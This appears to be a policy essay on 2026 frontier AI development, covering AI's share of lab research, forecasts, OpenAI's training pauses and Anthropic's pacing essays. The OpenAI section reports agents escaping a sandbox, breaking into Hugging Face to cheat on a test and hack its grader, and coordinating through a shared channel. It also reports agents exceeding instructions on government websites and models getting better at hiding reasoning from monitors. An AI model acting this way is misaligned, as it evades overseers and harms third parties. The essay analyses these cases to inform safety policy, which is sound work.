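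In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct figure, estimating that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so Claude was in effect rating its own share of the work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promised to have outside evaluators from several organisations verify such figures.

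Even if accurate, the 26% figure measures the share of research that AI does, not how much faster research goes. If AI did its 26% instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, research would take 74% of the time and so go 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. At 50% it would go twice as fast, and at 90% ten times as fast. A company could therefore hand over a quarter of its research with little visible effect, then see progress accelerate suddenly as AI took over the last human tasks. The real relationship is messier, because AI also speeds up work that people lead, and a shortage of computing power can slow everything down.

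Surveying the staff is not much better. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that it did not adequately support its case about automated research. METR thought the report's survey of how staff used the models gave little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at answering them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. Today's tools are far better, but nothing suggests that people have become better at judging their own speed.

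OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. The company warned that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much as coding and experiments had, since research has many other bottlenecks.

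In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) gives some of the figures behind this finding. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

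Six weeks later the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression by calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He spoke after Google released four versions of Gemini 4 in just over five weeks. Faisal (2026) noted in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that he did not go as far as claiming the self-improvement loop runs on its own.

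The two statements can both be true. A company can release models more often without improving them faster. AI may also be doing a lot of work just to keep progress steady as the remaining problems get harder, which would make it a major factor without causing any acceleration. But the statements were also made to different audiences. A finding of acceleration invites demands for more safeguards when it appears in a safety report, but it makes the company look successful in an interview with the Financial Times.

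Outside measurements don't settle the dispute. The Institute for Progress reported that Anthropic's benchmarking showed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August. When METR examined Anthropic from the inside in October, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very unsure about it.

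### What outsiders expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) seems to contradict the companies. In April and May, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

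The forecasters gave those dates on the assumption that the milestone comes this century, so they are less confident than they sound. If an expert gives it an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, a median of 2050 means only a 40% chance of arrival by 2050.

The panel's milestone is also much broader than the letter's. AI could automate machine-learning research in 2028 and still do worse than the best judges or therapists in 2045. But that would be strange if the signatories are right about what automated research could do, because an AI that rapidly improved itself would presumably not need another 17 years to master the remaining desk jobs. Anyone who accepts the panel's dates must therefore think either that fully automated research is a long way off or that it will speed up AI progress much less than the signatories fear. The panel also answered before most of the summer's results and breaches.

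Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) compared the company's staff with the American public. In August, 91% of the employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about how long it would keep improving, which a person can't settle just by working near the latest model.

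### Whose forecast should a developer act on?

A developer should act on all its evidence, including the disagreement of capable outsiders. If Anthropic's researchers put the chance of fully automated research within two years at 60% and equally well-informed forecasters put it at 5%, the company has some reason to use an estimate lower than 60%. Giving the two estimates equal weight would produce 32.5%. The exact number hardly matters for precautions that are easy to take, since a safeguard worth having at any probability above 3% is worth having on either forecast. The choice of forecast is decisive only for burdensome measures, such as a long pause that makes sense above 50%.

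Employees have seen unreleased models and failed experiments, and they know how much computing power is on its way, so they are better judges than outsiders of the next six or 12 months. That knowledge helps less in predicting whether a trend will last until 2030. Employees' views are also not independent of one another, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join an AI company, and once there they read the same internal messages. 500 signatures from Anthropic are therefore much weaker evidence than 500 separate investigations.

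A developer that relies on secret evidence also makes it harder for others to act, because a government can't use data it hasn't seen to justify slowing an industry. If the developer believes its secret evidence shows that everyone should slow down, it has a duty to let someone independent examine that evidence, even if doing so shrinks its lead.

Commercial interest can distort a forecast in either direction. The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for* reported that Sekhon, who had signed the letter, called the industry's spending a bet on recursive self-improvement and admitted that current revenue can't justify it. Companies making that bet need investors to believe that automated research is close. The blog post *We Should Slow Down* adds that they have debts, which make them less likely to slow down even if their forecast is right. But the same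 companies gain by finding that nothing has changed when a forecast would trigger a safeguard.

Outsiders should discount what such a company announces. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that automated research is near. If the company would announce that it is near 90% of the time when this is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the announcement should raise their estimate only to 27%. If a disinterested expert would make the same announcement 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the expert's announcement should raise their estimate from 20% to 69%.

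The company can't use that discount as an excuse to dismiss its own evidence. It knows what it has observed, even if it also profits from talking about the danger. Because it has an interest in the forecast, someone else should check whether the date is too early or too late. The company should also use the same forecast for fundraising and safety planning, rather than raising money on 2028 and preparing for 2050 because those dates suit it. An investor can reasonably spend billions on a 20% chance of automated research by 2028, but the safety team then has to plan for the same 20%.

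### Choosing not to know

A developer could try to avoid a duty to pause by not measuring how much AI is speeding up its research, because it would then never learn that it had crossed a threshold. If duty depends only on what the developer believes, it would have no duty to pause.

Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) deals with this kind of case. Smith describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. The doctor didn't know the treatment was dangerous because they hadn't read a recent issue of a medical journal that explained the danger. Smith separates the "benighting act", by which someone fails to improve their knowledge or makes it worse, from the later "unwitting" act that does the harm. The ignorance is culpable if the benighting act was itself blameworthy and the later wrong was among the risks the person knew they were running.

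Developers can fail in each of the ways that Smith distinguishes. A company might not run the test, which is a failure to investigate. It might keep no records or turn away outside evaluators, which stops it from finding out later. Or it might have the figures and not draw the obvious conclusion. OpenAI trained models for months without noticing that they shared what amounted to a message board, and found out only after the attack on Hugging Face. Whether that ignorance was culpable depends on what monitoring a careful developer would have had.

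The company's fault can lie in its earlier decision not to test for danger. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the next training run is dangerous, and that a pause means a loss of 1 and a disaster a loss of 20. Without a test, going ahead has an expected loss of 0.04 × 20 = 0.8, which is less than the loss from pausing, so the company can truthfully claim that going ahead was the better choice given what it knew. But suppose it could have run a reliable test at a loss of 0.1 and paused only if the test showed that the run was dangerous. The expected loss would have been 0.1 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.14. The company was therefore wrong to skip the test, and it can't defend the training run by saying it didn't know about the danger, because it chose not to find out.

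Smith found it much harder to say whether the doctor is to blame for the injury as well as for neglecting the journal. A second doctor might also neglect it but never treat a premature baby, and it seems odd that luck alone should make one doctor worse than the other. A developer doesn't need to resolve that question before deciding what to do next. Both doctors ought to have read the journal, and likewise a company that doesn't know whether its research is running out of control ought to find out before it speeds up further.

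Anthropic and OpenAI have described what uncontrolled self-improvement could do, so they know what they would risk by not investigating. A rival that has published no warning can't plead ignorance either, because the letter and the measurements are public. But a company that investigates fairly and reaches the wrong answer has an excuse. If Google investigated properly in October and found no acceleration, it did nothing wrong by relying on that result, even if later evidence overturns it.

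But blame comes late, and a company that carefully examines how much of its research AI is doing may lose ground to one that doesn't. Critics could quote Anthropic's 26%, but had no such number for a developer that published nothing. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. If the law also required every developer to measure how much of its research AI is doing, a company could no longer gain an advantage by not measuring it.

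## OpenAI's training pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI halted some of its most advanced training twice between July and October 2026. Both times its AI agents had done things nobody had asked them to do, and the first time test results from a new model also worried the company. No forecast of AGI triggered either pause.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. During an evaluation, an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox (a closed testing environment), got into Hugging Face's systems and came back with an answer. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, adds that the agent worked with other agents, that it was trying to cheat on its test, and that OpenAI did not know it had escaped. The attack became public in July. Altman called the attack OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call in the Fortune interview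 *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the agents did not try to manipulate people, but that they went against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings (Pachocki, 2026). Their training had apparently taught them a particular rule better than the general principle behind it.

OpenAI had a smaller warning that summer. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 20 July, describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access to it and used the failures to write better tests. That pause did not stop the development of new models, and Fortune (2026) described the August slowdown as the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety.

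### What stopped and what continued

The second cause of the August slowdown was Astra, a model that OpenAI had not yet released and that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it had promised to halt. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

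Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the fullest account of what the company had stopped. The September halt is less well documented. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported how it began, and KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported how it ended.

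| When | What OpenAI halted | What had to happen before it restarted |
|---|---|---|
| July, straight after the attack | Running its best models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | Staff built a more secure route for running code, then checked each kind of work separately |
| From 7 August | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | The work had to move to isolated environments with more monitoring |
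| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | OpenAI strengthened and attacked its own research environments, and monitored more of its training |
| Still on hold on 18 August | The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | OpenAI wanted to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment in smaller runs |
| From 25 September | Training of its latest models | OpenAI had to be "confident" that it had additional safeguards |

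Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. In its August post, OpenAI didn't mention halting the earlier stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Smaller training runs and some work on Astra continued, and OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research into the new environments first. It released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after warning that the model might be critical.

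Harrison Dupré called the August slowdown an "indefinite training halt", whereas OpenAI wrote of the two-week pause in the past tense. Both descriptions have some basis, because the largest run was still on hold. OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, said that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". TechSpot noted that OpenAI had not said when the slowdown started or when training would return to its usual pace.

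OpenAI halted training for the second time on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, agents reposted public information elsewhere on the internet. No private information seems to have leaked. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI later said the halt covered testing as well as training, and linked it to an agent's escape from a training sandbox. Both explanations may be right, since several incidents came to light at around the same time.

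OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning and the internal use of its most advanced models. The halt therefore lasted at most four weeks, and less if training restarted before the announcement. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had tightened its security and barred its models from the internet during training.

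OpenAI set all of these conditions itself and decided when it had met them. Whether it is "confident" is much harder for an outsider to check than some of the other conditions, which are specific enough to verify. Under the August rules, for instance, automated monitors cover every reinforcement learning run that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

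### Three triggers

OpenAI's framework contains a capability threshold, which in August worked roughly as its designers intended. The company reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August and published it the next day. It acted because it could not rule out the danger. The expected date of AGI made no difference, as with Anthropic's original thresholds.

But the threshold did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because it required a halt only at the critical level and OpenAI had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level below that. A less capable agent still did real damage because its sandbox was not secure enough. The risk from a training run depends on security as well as on the model, so a threshold based only on the model will miss some of it.

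That left the incident itself as the trigger. Incidents have some advantages over forecasts. Like test results, they can persuade people who disagree about when AGI will arrive. Engineers can also learn from an incident what to repair, and the pause can end once they have repaired it. A developer that stops because AGI may be two years away has no particular fault to fix. Commercial aviation became safe partly by investigating one crash after another.

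Aviation could learn that way because each crash killed a limited number of people and left investigators time to act before the next one. Neither condition is certain to hold for AI. Suppose a company takes two months to discover and understand a failure. If the length of task its models can complete doubles every four months, they will manage tasks about 41% longer by then. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the tasks would be four times as long, and the repairs might be for a system the company no longer used.

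Good security can also delay the warning. If a developer's sandboxes contain its models until they are very capable, its first serious incident will involve a very capable model. A long period without incidents is therefore poor evidence that a developer can safely continue, though that is no reason to build weaker sandboxes.

The trigger also works only if someone notices the incident and reports it. The agents visited the government websites in the summer, but the public didn't hear about it until late September. Fortune (2026) reported that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that OpenAI had failed to disclose it. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents which appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. When Axios asked OpenAI's Dean Ball about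 a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, he answered, "Right now we don't have one". Without such a policy, a company can choose which of its failures to disclose.

A duty to pause only after an incident is therefore too weak on its own. It would be reasonable if the first serious failure were certain to be survivable and quickly discovered, but developers expect their systems to become more dangerous and harder to monitor. It would be better to pause after smaller failures, as OpenAI did when it paused access to its long-running model after limited internal use, though it did not take the same precaution with every system that could run code.

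### What Pachocki expected

Pachocki, OpenAI's leading scientist, published *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, three days after the release of Astra. It is the clearest statement of what he expected. Based on internal results, he had "a strong expectation" that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. He thought the next few years could bring jumps in capability at least as large as those of the previous three years, and he was concerned that nobody was prepared.

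His case for caution rests mainly on two technical problems. The first is that alignment may not carry over to new situations. Developers can reward a model for good behaviour during training, but it may behave differently in situations training did not cover, as the agents at Hugging Face did. They can also start from a model that already tends to reason in well-meaning ways, but if they then train it hard to achieve difficult goals, it may learn to distort that reasoning to justify whatever gets results.

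The second problem is that developers are losing their best means of checking. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they act, and OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what they write, so that training doesn't teach them to hide anything. Pachocki reported that monitoring this reasoning was becoming less reliable, for three reasons. The reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

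He thought no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer", so he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared minimum safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He also wrote that OpenAI would unilaterally hold off on further scaling when needed.

Pachocki's "for much longer" was a forecast of when capabilities would outpace the means of controlling them, not of when AGI would arrive. That is much closer to what a developer needs to know before deciding to stop. Someone who thought AGI was 20 years away could make the same forecast if monitoring was failing now. However, Pachocki gave no date and no measurement that would show when capabilities had reached that point. OpenAI next halted training 19 days later, after more incidents.

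The strongest argument he saw for training much smarter models quickly was defence. AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, so people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents. He warned against letting this become "an excuse for recklessness". He also wrote that there was a narrow window to secure critical systems with the best available models, but that is a reason to use existing models, not necessarily to train the next one. And if a new model isn't reliably aligned, defenders would have to guard against the same model they were relying on.

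OpenAI nevertheless directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, because it believes it can't stay at the frontier otherwise. Pachocki stressed that this didn't mean he thought researchers as a whole should greatly speed up AI research. To manage the danger, he wanted both to direct automated research towards alignment and monitoring and to coordinate a slowdown.

Altman took a similar position that month, telling Fortune that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people could control and monitor it and that it would follow their intentions. This standard includes no exception for a company whose competitors are close behind. Altman agreed with Amodei's call for slower progress, but Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that he said pacing did not mean stopping innovation.

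### Should OpenAI have stopped sooner?

OpenAI had reason to foresee this kind of danger. It published its framework in December 2023 to plan for abilities that its models were still far from having. In autumn 2025 it set a goal of having an automated "research intern" in September 2026, and it reached that goal on schedule. Fortune reported that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work. A company that plans to use so many agents can predict that somebody will have to monitor them.

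Before the attack, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal use of its best models and its most advanced reinforcement learning. It did not monitor some other runs in which models could use tools. This was reasonable at first, when monitoring was scarce, but it became harder to defend as the agents grew more capable, especially after a model in limited internal use failed in ways that existing tests did not catch.

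Altman said that he had had "almost a decade" to get ready for this moment, but that he had not expected AI to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, on the equations that describe how fluids flow, as soon as it did. A developer can be roughly right about AGI and still be surprised by particular abilities. The safeguards it needs at a given time depend on those abilities, such as escaping from a sandbox, so a developer that expects to be surprised should leave a margin of safety.

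OpenAI's forecast gave it a reason to start the security work earlier, but it doesn't follow that it should have stopped all development in, say, May. If it had started that work earlier, it might have needed only a short pause, or none. The forecast could not show which training runs were unsafe, but OpenAI could have found out by checking which of its agents could run code or reach the internet unmonitored. It should have stopped those runs until it could monitor them, and it didn't need an incident or a forecast of AGI to know that.

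No company can guard against every failure in advance, so a defender of OpenAI might fairly dismiss criticism of any single sandbox flaw as hindsight. That defense is less persuasive for monitoring, because monitoring is there for when sandboxes fail.

### Cost and motive

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring inference, the work of running a model, takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference itself. If the total computing power for both is fixed, 1/1.2 = 83% of it is left for inference. OpenAI later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It has not published a figure in dollars or lost customers for either pause.

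OpenAI also paused while its nearest competitor continued. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that, days before the August announcement, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down. The US government did not help OpenAI hold others back. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America could not pause because China would not, and President Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

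Even so, OpenAI remained one of the leading developers, and Fortune wrote in mid-September that Astra had helped to strengthen its position. This is some evidence against the claim that no leading developer can pause alone without falling behind, but it doesn't show what would happen in a pause longer than a few weeks.

Sceptics have suggested less noble motives. TechSpot wondered how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced the August decision. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, discussed how Altman's support for a slowdown would affect OpenAI's planned share sale. Announcing that the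 next model may be too powerful to develop safely, and then releasing it a month later, also has advertising value.

Altman acknowledged part of this. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he said that focusing on safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies. Confidence has commercial value, and OpenAI was short of it after the attack on Hugging Face. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm has strong reasons to prevent a repeat, if only to avoid lawsuits and regulation.

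A self-interested pause still stops the training, so these motives don't make the safeguards any worse, but they do affect what to expect next time. After a public scandal, safety and commercial interest both favoured a pause. They would conflict if OpenAI found a danger that nobody outside the company knew about, just as a competitor was about to overtake it. The events of 2026 provide little evidence of what OpenAI would do then, and the lobbying against outside audits makes it harder for anyone to find out.

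### A limit relative to people

On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed rules that would apply before an incident. Pachocki had suggested the idea the week before. Newton (*Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, 2026) reports that people at an AI conference in Berkeley had debated such limits in early October.

Altman and Brockman set out two principles. The first is that developers should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that these limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future.

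A limit tied to a date works differently. Suppose safeguards are good enough for models up to level 10 on some scale, and today's models are at level 8 and gain one level a year. A two-year ban on training would hold models at level 8, though levels 9 and 10 would have been safe, and would then expire even if nobody had improved the safeguards. A cap at level 10 would let developers keep training for two years. If progress were three times as fast, they would reach the cap after eight months and still have to stop there. Like Anthropic's thresholds, the cap doesn't depend on a forecast.

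It does depend on a way to measure capability, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". As a model reads a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next, so a lower score means better prediction. If a model gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the geometric mean is √(1/2 × 1/8) = 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely words.

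Perplexity usually falls fairly predictably as developers add computing power, so a company could estimate before a training run whether the model would cross the threshold. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a model can become much more dangerous through reinforcement learning or better tools without predicting text any better. Scores are also comparable only if everyone tests on the same text in the same way. Pachocki wrote that AI could be very dangerous once it matches enough human abilities, even if it doesn't match all of them, which makes any single number an uncertain guide to how dangerous a model is.

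The education technology writer Stephen Downes called OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point about the first principle, because OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't. If "people" includes people who use AI, the limit could also rise with the technology it is meant to restrain. The second principle could have more force if someone other than the developer judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

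OpenAI says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Perplexity may be a better measure of how well people can monitor models than of danger in general, because Pachocki linked improvements in the text-reading stage of training to models that can do more without writing down their reasoning. He had reported in September that OpenAI could rely on that written reasoning less and less. The first threshold may therefore be close, but OpenAI has not said how unreliable monitoring would have to become before training must stop.

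## Anthropic's 2026 pacing essays and its delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, the day OpenAI proposed its cap, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model until at least January. He had been calling for slower progress since September. OpenAI had halted training mainly because its agents misbehaved, but Amodei's case for slowing down also included a forecast of what AI might soon be able to do.

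### Coxon's resignation

Amodei published his first essay four days after the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Coxon had spent three years pretraining models (the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data), first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. On 8 September he wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

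Coxon mentioned a date, but his complaint doesn't depend on it. He accused both companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety, which would be just as serious a charge if superintelligence were 20 years away. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next morning, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, that Hubinger had admitted Anthropic had no plan yet. That admission would also be just as serious on a 20-year timeline.

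A researcher who resigns is much like a company that pauses alone, because someone else can take over the work. Coxon's departure can hardly have slowed Anthropic down, but it alarmed members of Congress, and Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. People who want a leading company to pause alone can cite this to argue that a public pause might achieve more by attracting attention than by preventing work.

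### Two reasons to slow down

In January Amodei had dismissed the idea of substantially slowing AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei wanted every leading company to act as if its own agents had carried out the attack, because milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

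In his view, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars and keep growing as AI became more powerful.

This forecast is more useful than Amodei's earlier ones about powerful AI because it describes a particular danger and the conditions that would produce it. The danger arises if capabilities keep rising while alignment stays about as bad as it was, so a developer can reduce it by changing either. The forecast also has a fairly precise window, March to September 2027. But Amodei again gave no probability, and a year without a botnet would not prove him wrong about what a swarm could have done.

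The attack and the forecast support each other. The attack showed that one company's agents were unsafe in the summer of 2026, but OpenAI might have responded by repairing its sandboxes and continuing at full speed. If the forecast is right, that might not be enough, because the next failure could involve much more capable agents. Without the attack, the forecast would have given much less reason to think those agents would do anything so destructive.

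Amodei proposed three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access that employees have. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult for competitors.
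3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify that the other side complies.

Only the second and third steps would slow anyone down. Embedded evaluators can check whether a developer keeps a promise to go slower, but Anthropic committed in September only to admitting the evaluators, not to slowing down by any stated amount.

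### What the extra time is for

Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the question was always what anyone would do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying their alignment to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He believed researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even a year or two more before models reached critical capabilities.

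Amodei is right that there is more to study now, but the comparison with bacteria is too dismissive of earlier research, including his own. In Part 2, he recalls working on AI's risks as early as 2016. That year, with only simple systems to learn from, he and his co-authors published a list of concrete safety problems. The list included reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to collect its reward without doing what its designers wanted. Ten years later, the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hack the grader scoring them.

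By 2023 researchers had better material and could study deception without a 2026 model. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described a test in which the model told a human worker that it had a vision impairment, so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. In January 2024, Anthropic's researchers reported that they had trained models to hide harmful behaviour and that standard safety training had failed to remove it.

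Other useful work needed no advanced models. Companies could have better protected their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei gave weight security as one of the two main purposes of Anthropic's delay in November 2026, and the company could have used extra time for it three years earlier. Legislators could have worked on testing rules, which Amodei recommended to the US Senate in July 2023. Governments could have started developing ways to verify an agreement with China.

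Amodei could reply that nobody needed a pause to do these things. Three and a half years passed between the open letter and his essay, seven times as long as the pause the letter requested, and governments used little of that time. This is a good reason to doubt that six months would have changed much. But if every subsequent model had arrived six months later, legislators and security engineers would have had six more months before the breaches of 2026. Some work goes no faster when models improve. For that work, a month gained early helps as much as a month gained late, unless a compute overhang cancels the gain.

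Amodei's argument is therefore strongest for technical alignment research. In that area, it is consistent with the models that support a late pause, and it implies that the duty to slow down depends partly on how much researchers can learn from existing systems.

The date still matters because it determines how much difference an extra year makes. Suppose two developers have models that are equally good for research. One expects critical capabilities in 20 years, so another year would add 5% to its research time. The other expects them in one year, so another year would double its research time. But if the models were too primitive to learn from, the extra year wouldn't help even the second developer with alignment. On Amodei's reasoning, a developer has a strong reason to slow down only if it expects critical capabilities soon and its models are advanced enough to learn from.

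Safety research needs computing power as well as time. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In one case, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces that chance to 51%. Where the initial chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also took computing power from capability research.

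These figures depend heavily on the model's assumption about how productive safety research is, and a 51% chance of catastrophe would still be appalling. But they suggest a developer that expects transformative AI soon could do a good deal to reduce the risk before slowing its capability research. It could serve fewer customers and give the freed computing power to its safety researchers. This would reduce its revenue but wouldn't require an agreement with anyone.

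### The lead over China as a limit

Amodei argued that democracies should not slow down by more than their lead over China. In a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), he wrote that if they do, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead and create a significant risk to national security.

That lead is short. In May, Anthropic wrote that democracies had a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese laboratories were "not far behind" in model intelligence. In November, Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. He had hoped for an extra year or two, so his limit rules out most of that delay unless the lead grows or China also slows down.

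The lead could grow if chip controls work, but a nearer date gives the controls less time to widen it and so allows a shorter delay. Suppose a dangerous capability is 12 months of work away for American companies and 18 months away for Chinese ones. If both progress at the same speed, the American companies can delay by up to six months and still arrive first. If a chip shortage slows the Chinese companies to three-quarters of that speed, they need 24 months, and the possible delay grows to 12 months. If the capability were instead 60 months away for the American companies and 66 for the Chinese ones, the same controls would allow a delay of 28 months, provided the controls lasted that long.

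The blog post *America First* suggests that an American slowdown might not shrink the American lead. Foreign developers of open models may owe much of their progress to American work, in which case slower progress in the United States would slow them too. The post describes this as speculation. American companies are trying to stop rivals from training models on their models' output, and the effect would be weaker if they got better at it.

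In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) doubted that the lead matters as much as Amodei thinks. Bauschard agreed that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asked which capabilities the lead is supposed to be in, how large it has to be and how long it has to last. A slightly better model doesn't obviously produce military domination, because manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. And if AI became powerful enough to make those things irrelevant, Bauschard saw no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

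Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, accepts that the lead is short but reaches the opposite conclusion from Amodei. Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead, so safety probably requires an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and was determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

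If safety work takes years, Amodei's limit leaves the world depending on his third step, the hardest to achieve. The weakness of Lifland's plan is that the initial pause uses up part of the lead, so if negotiations failed, American companies would have less time for caution afterwards. Whether the pause is worth that risk depends mostly on how likely China is to agree.

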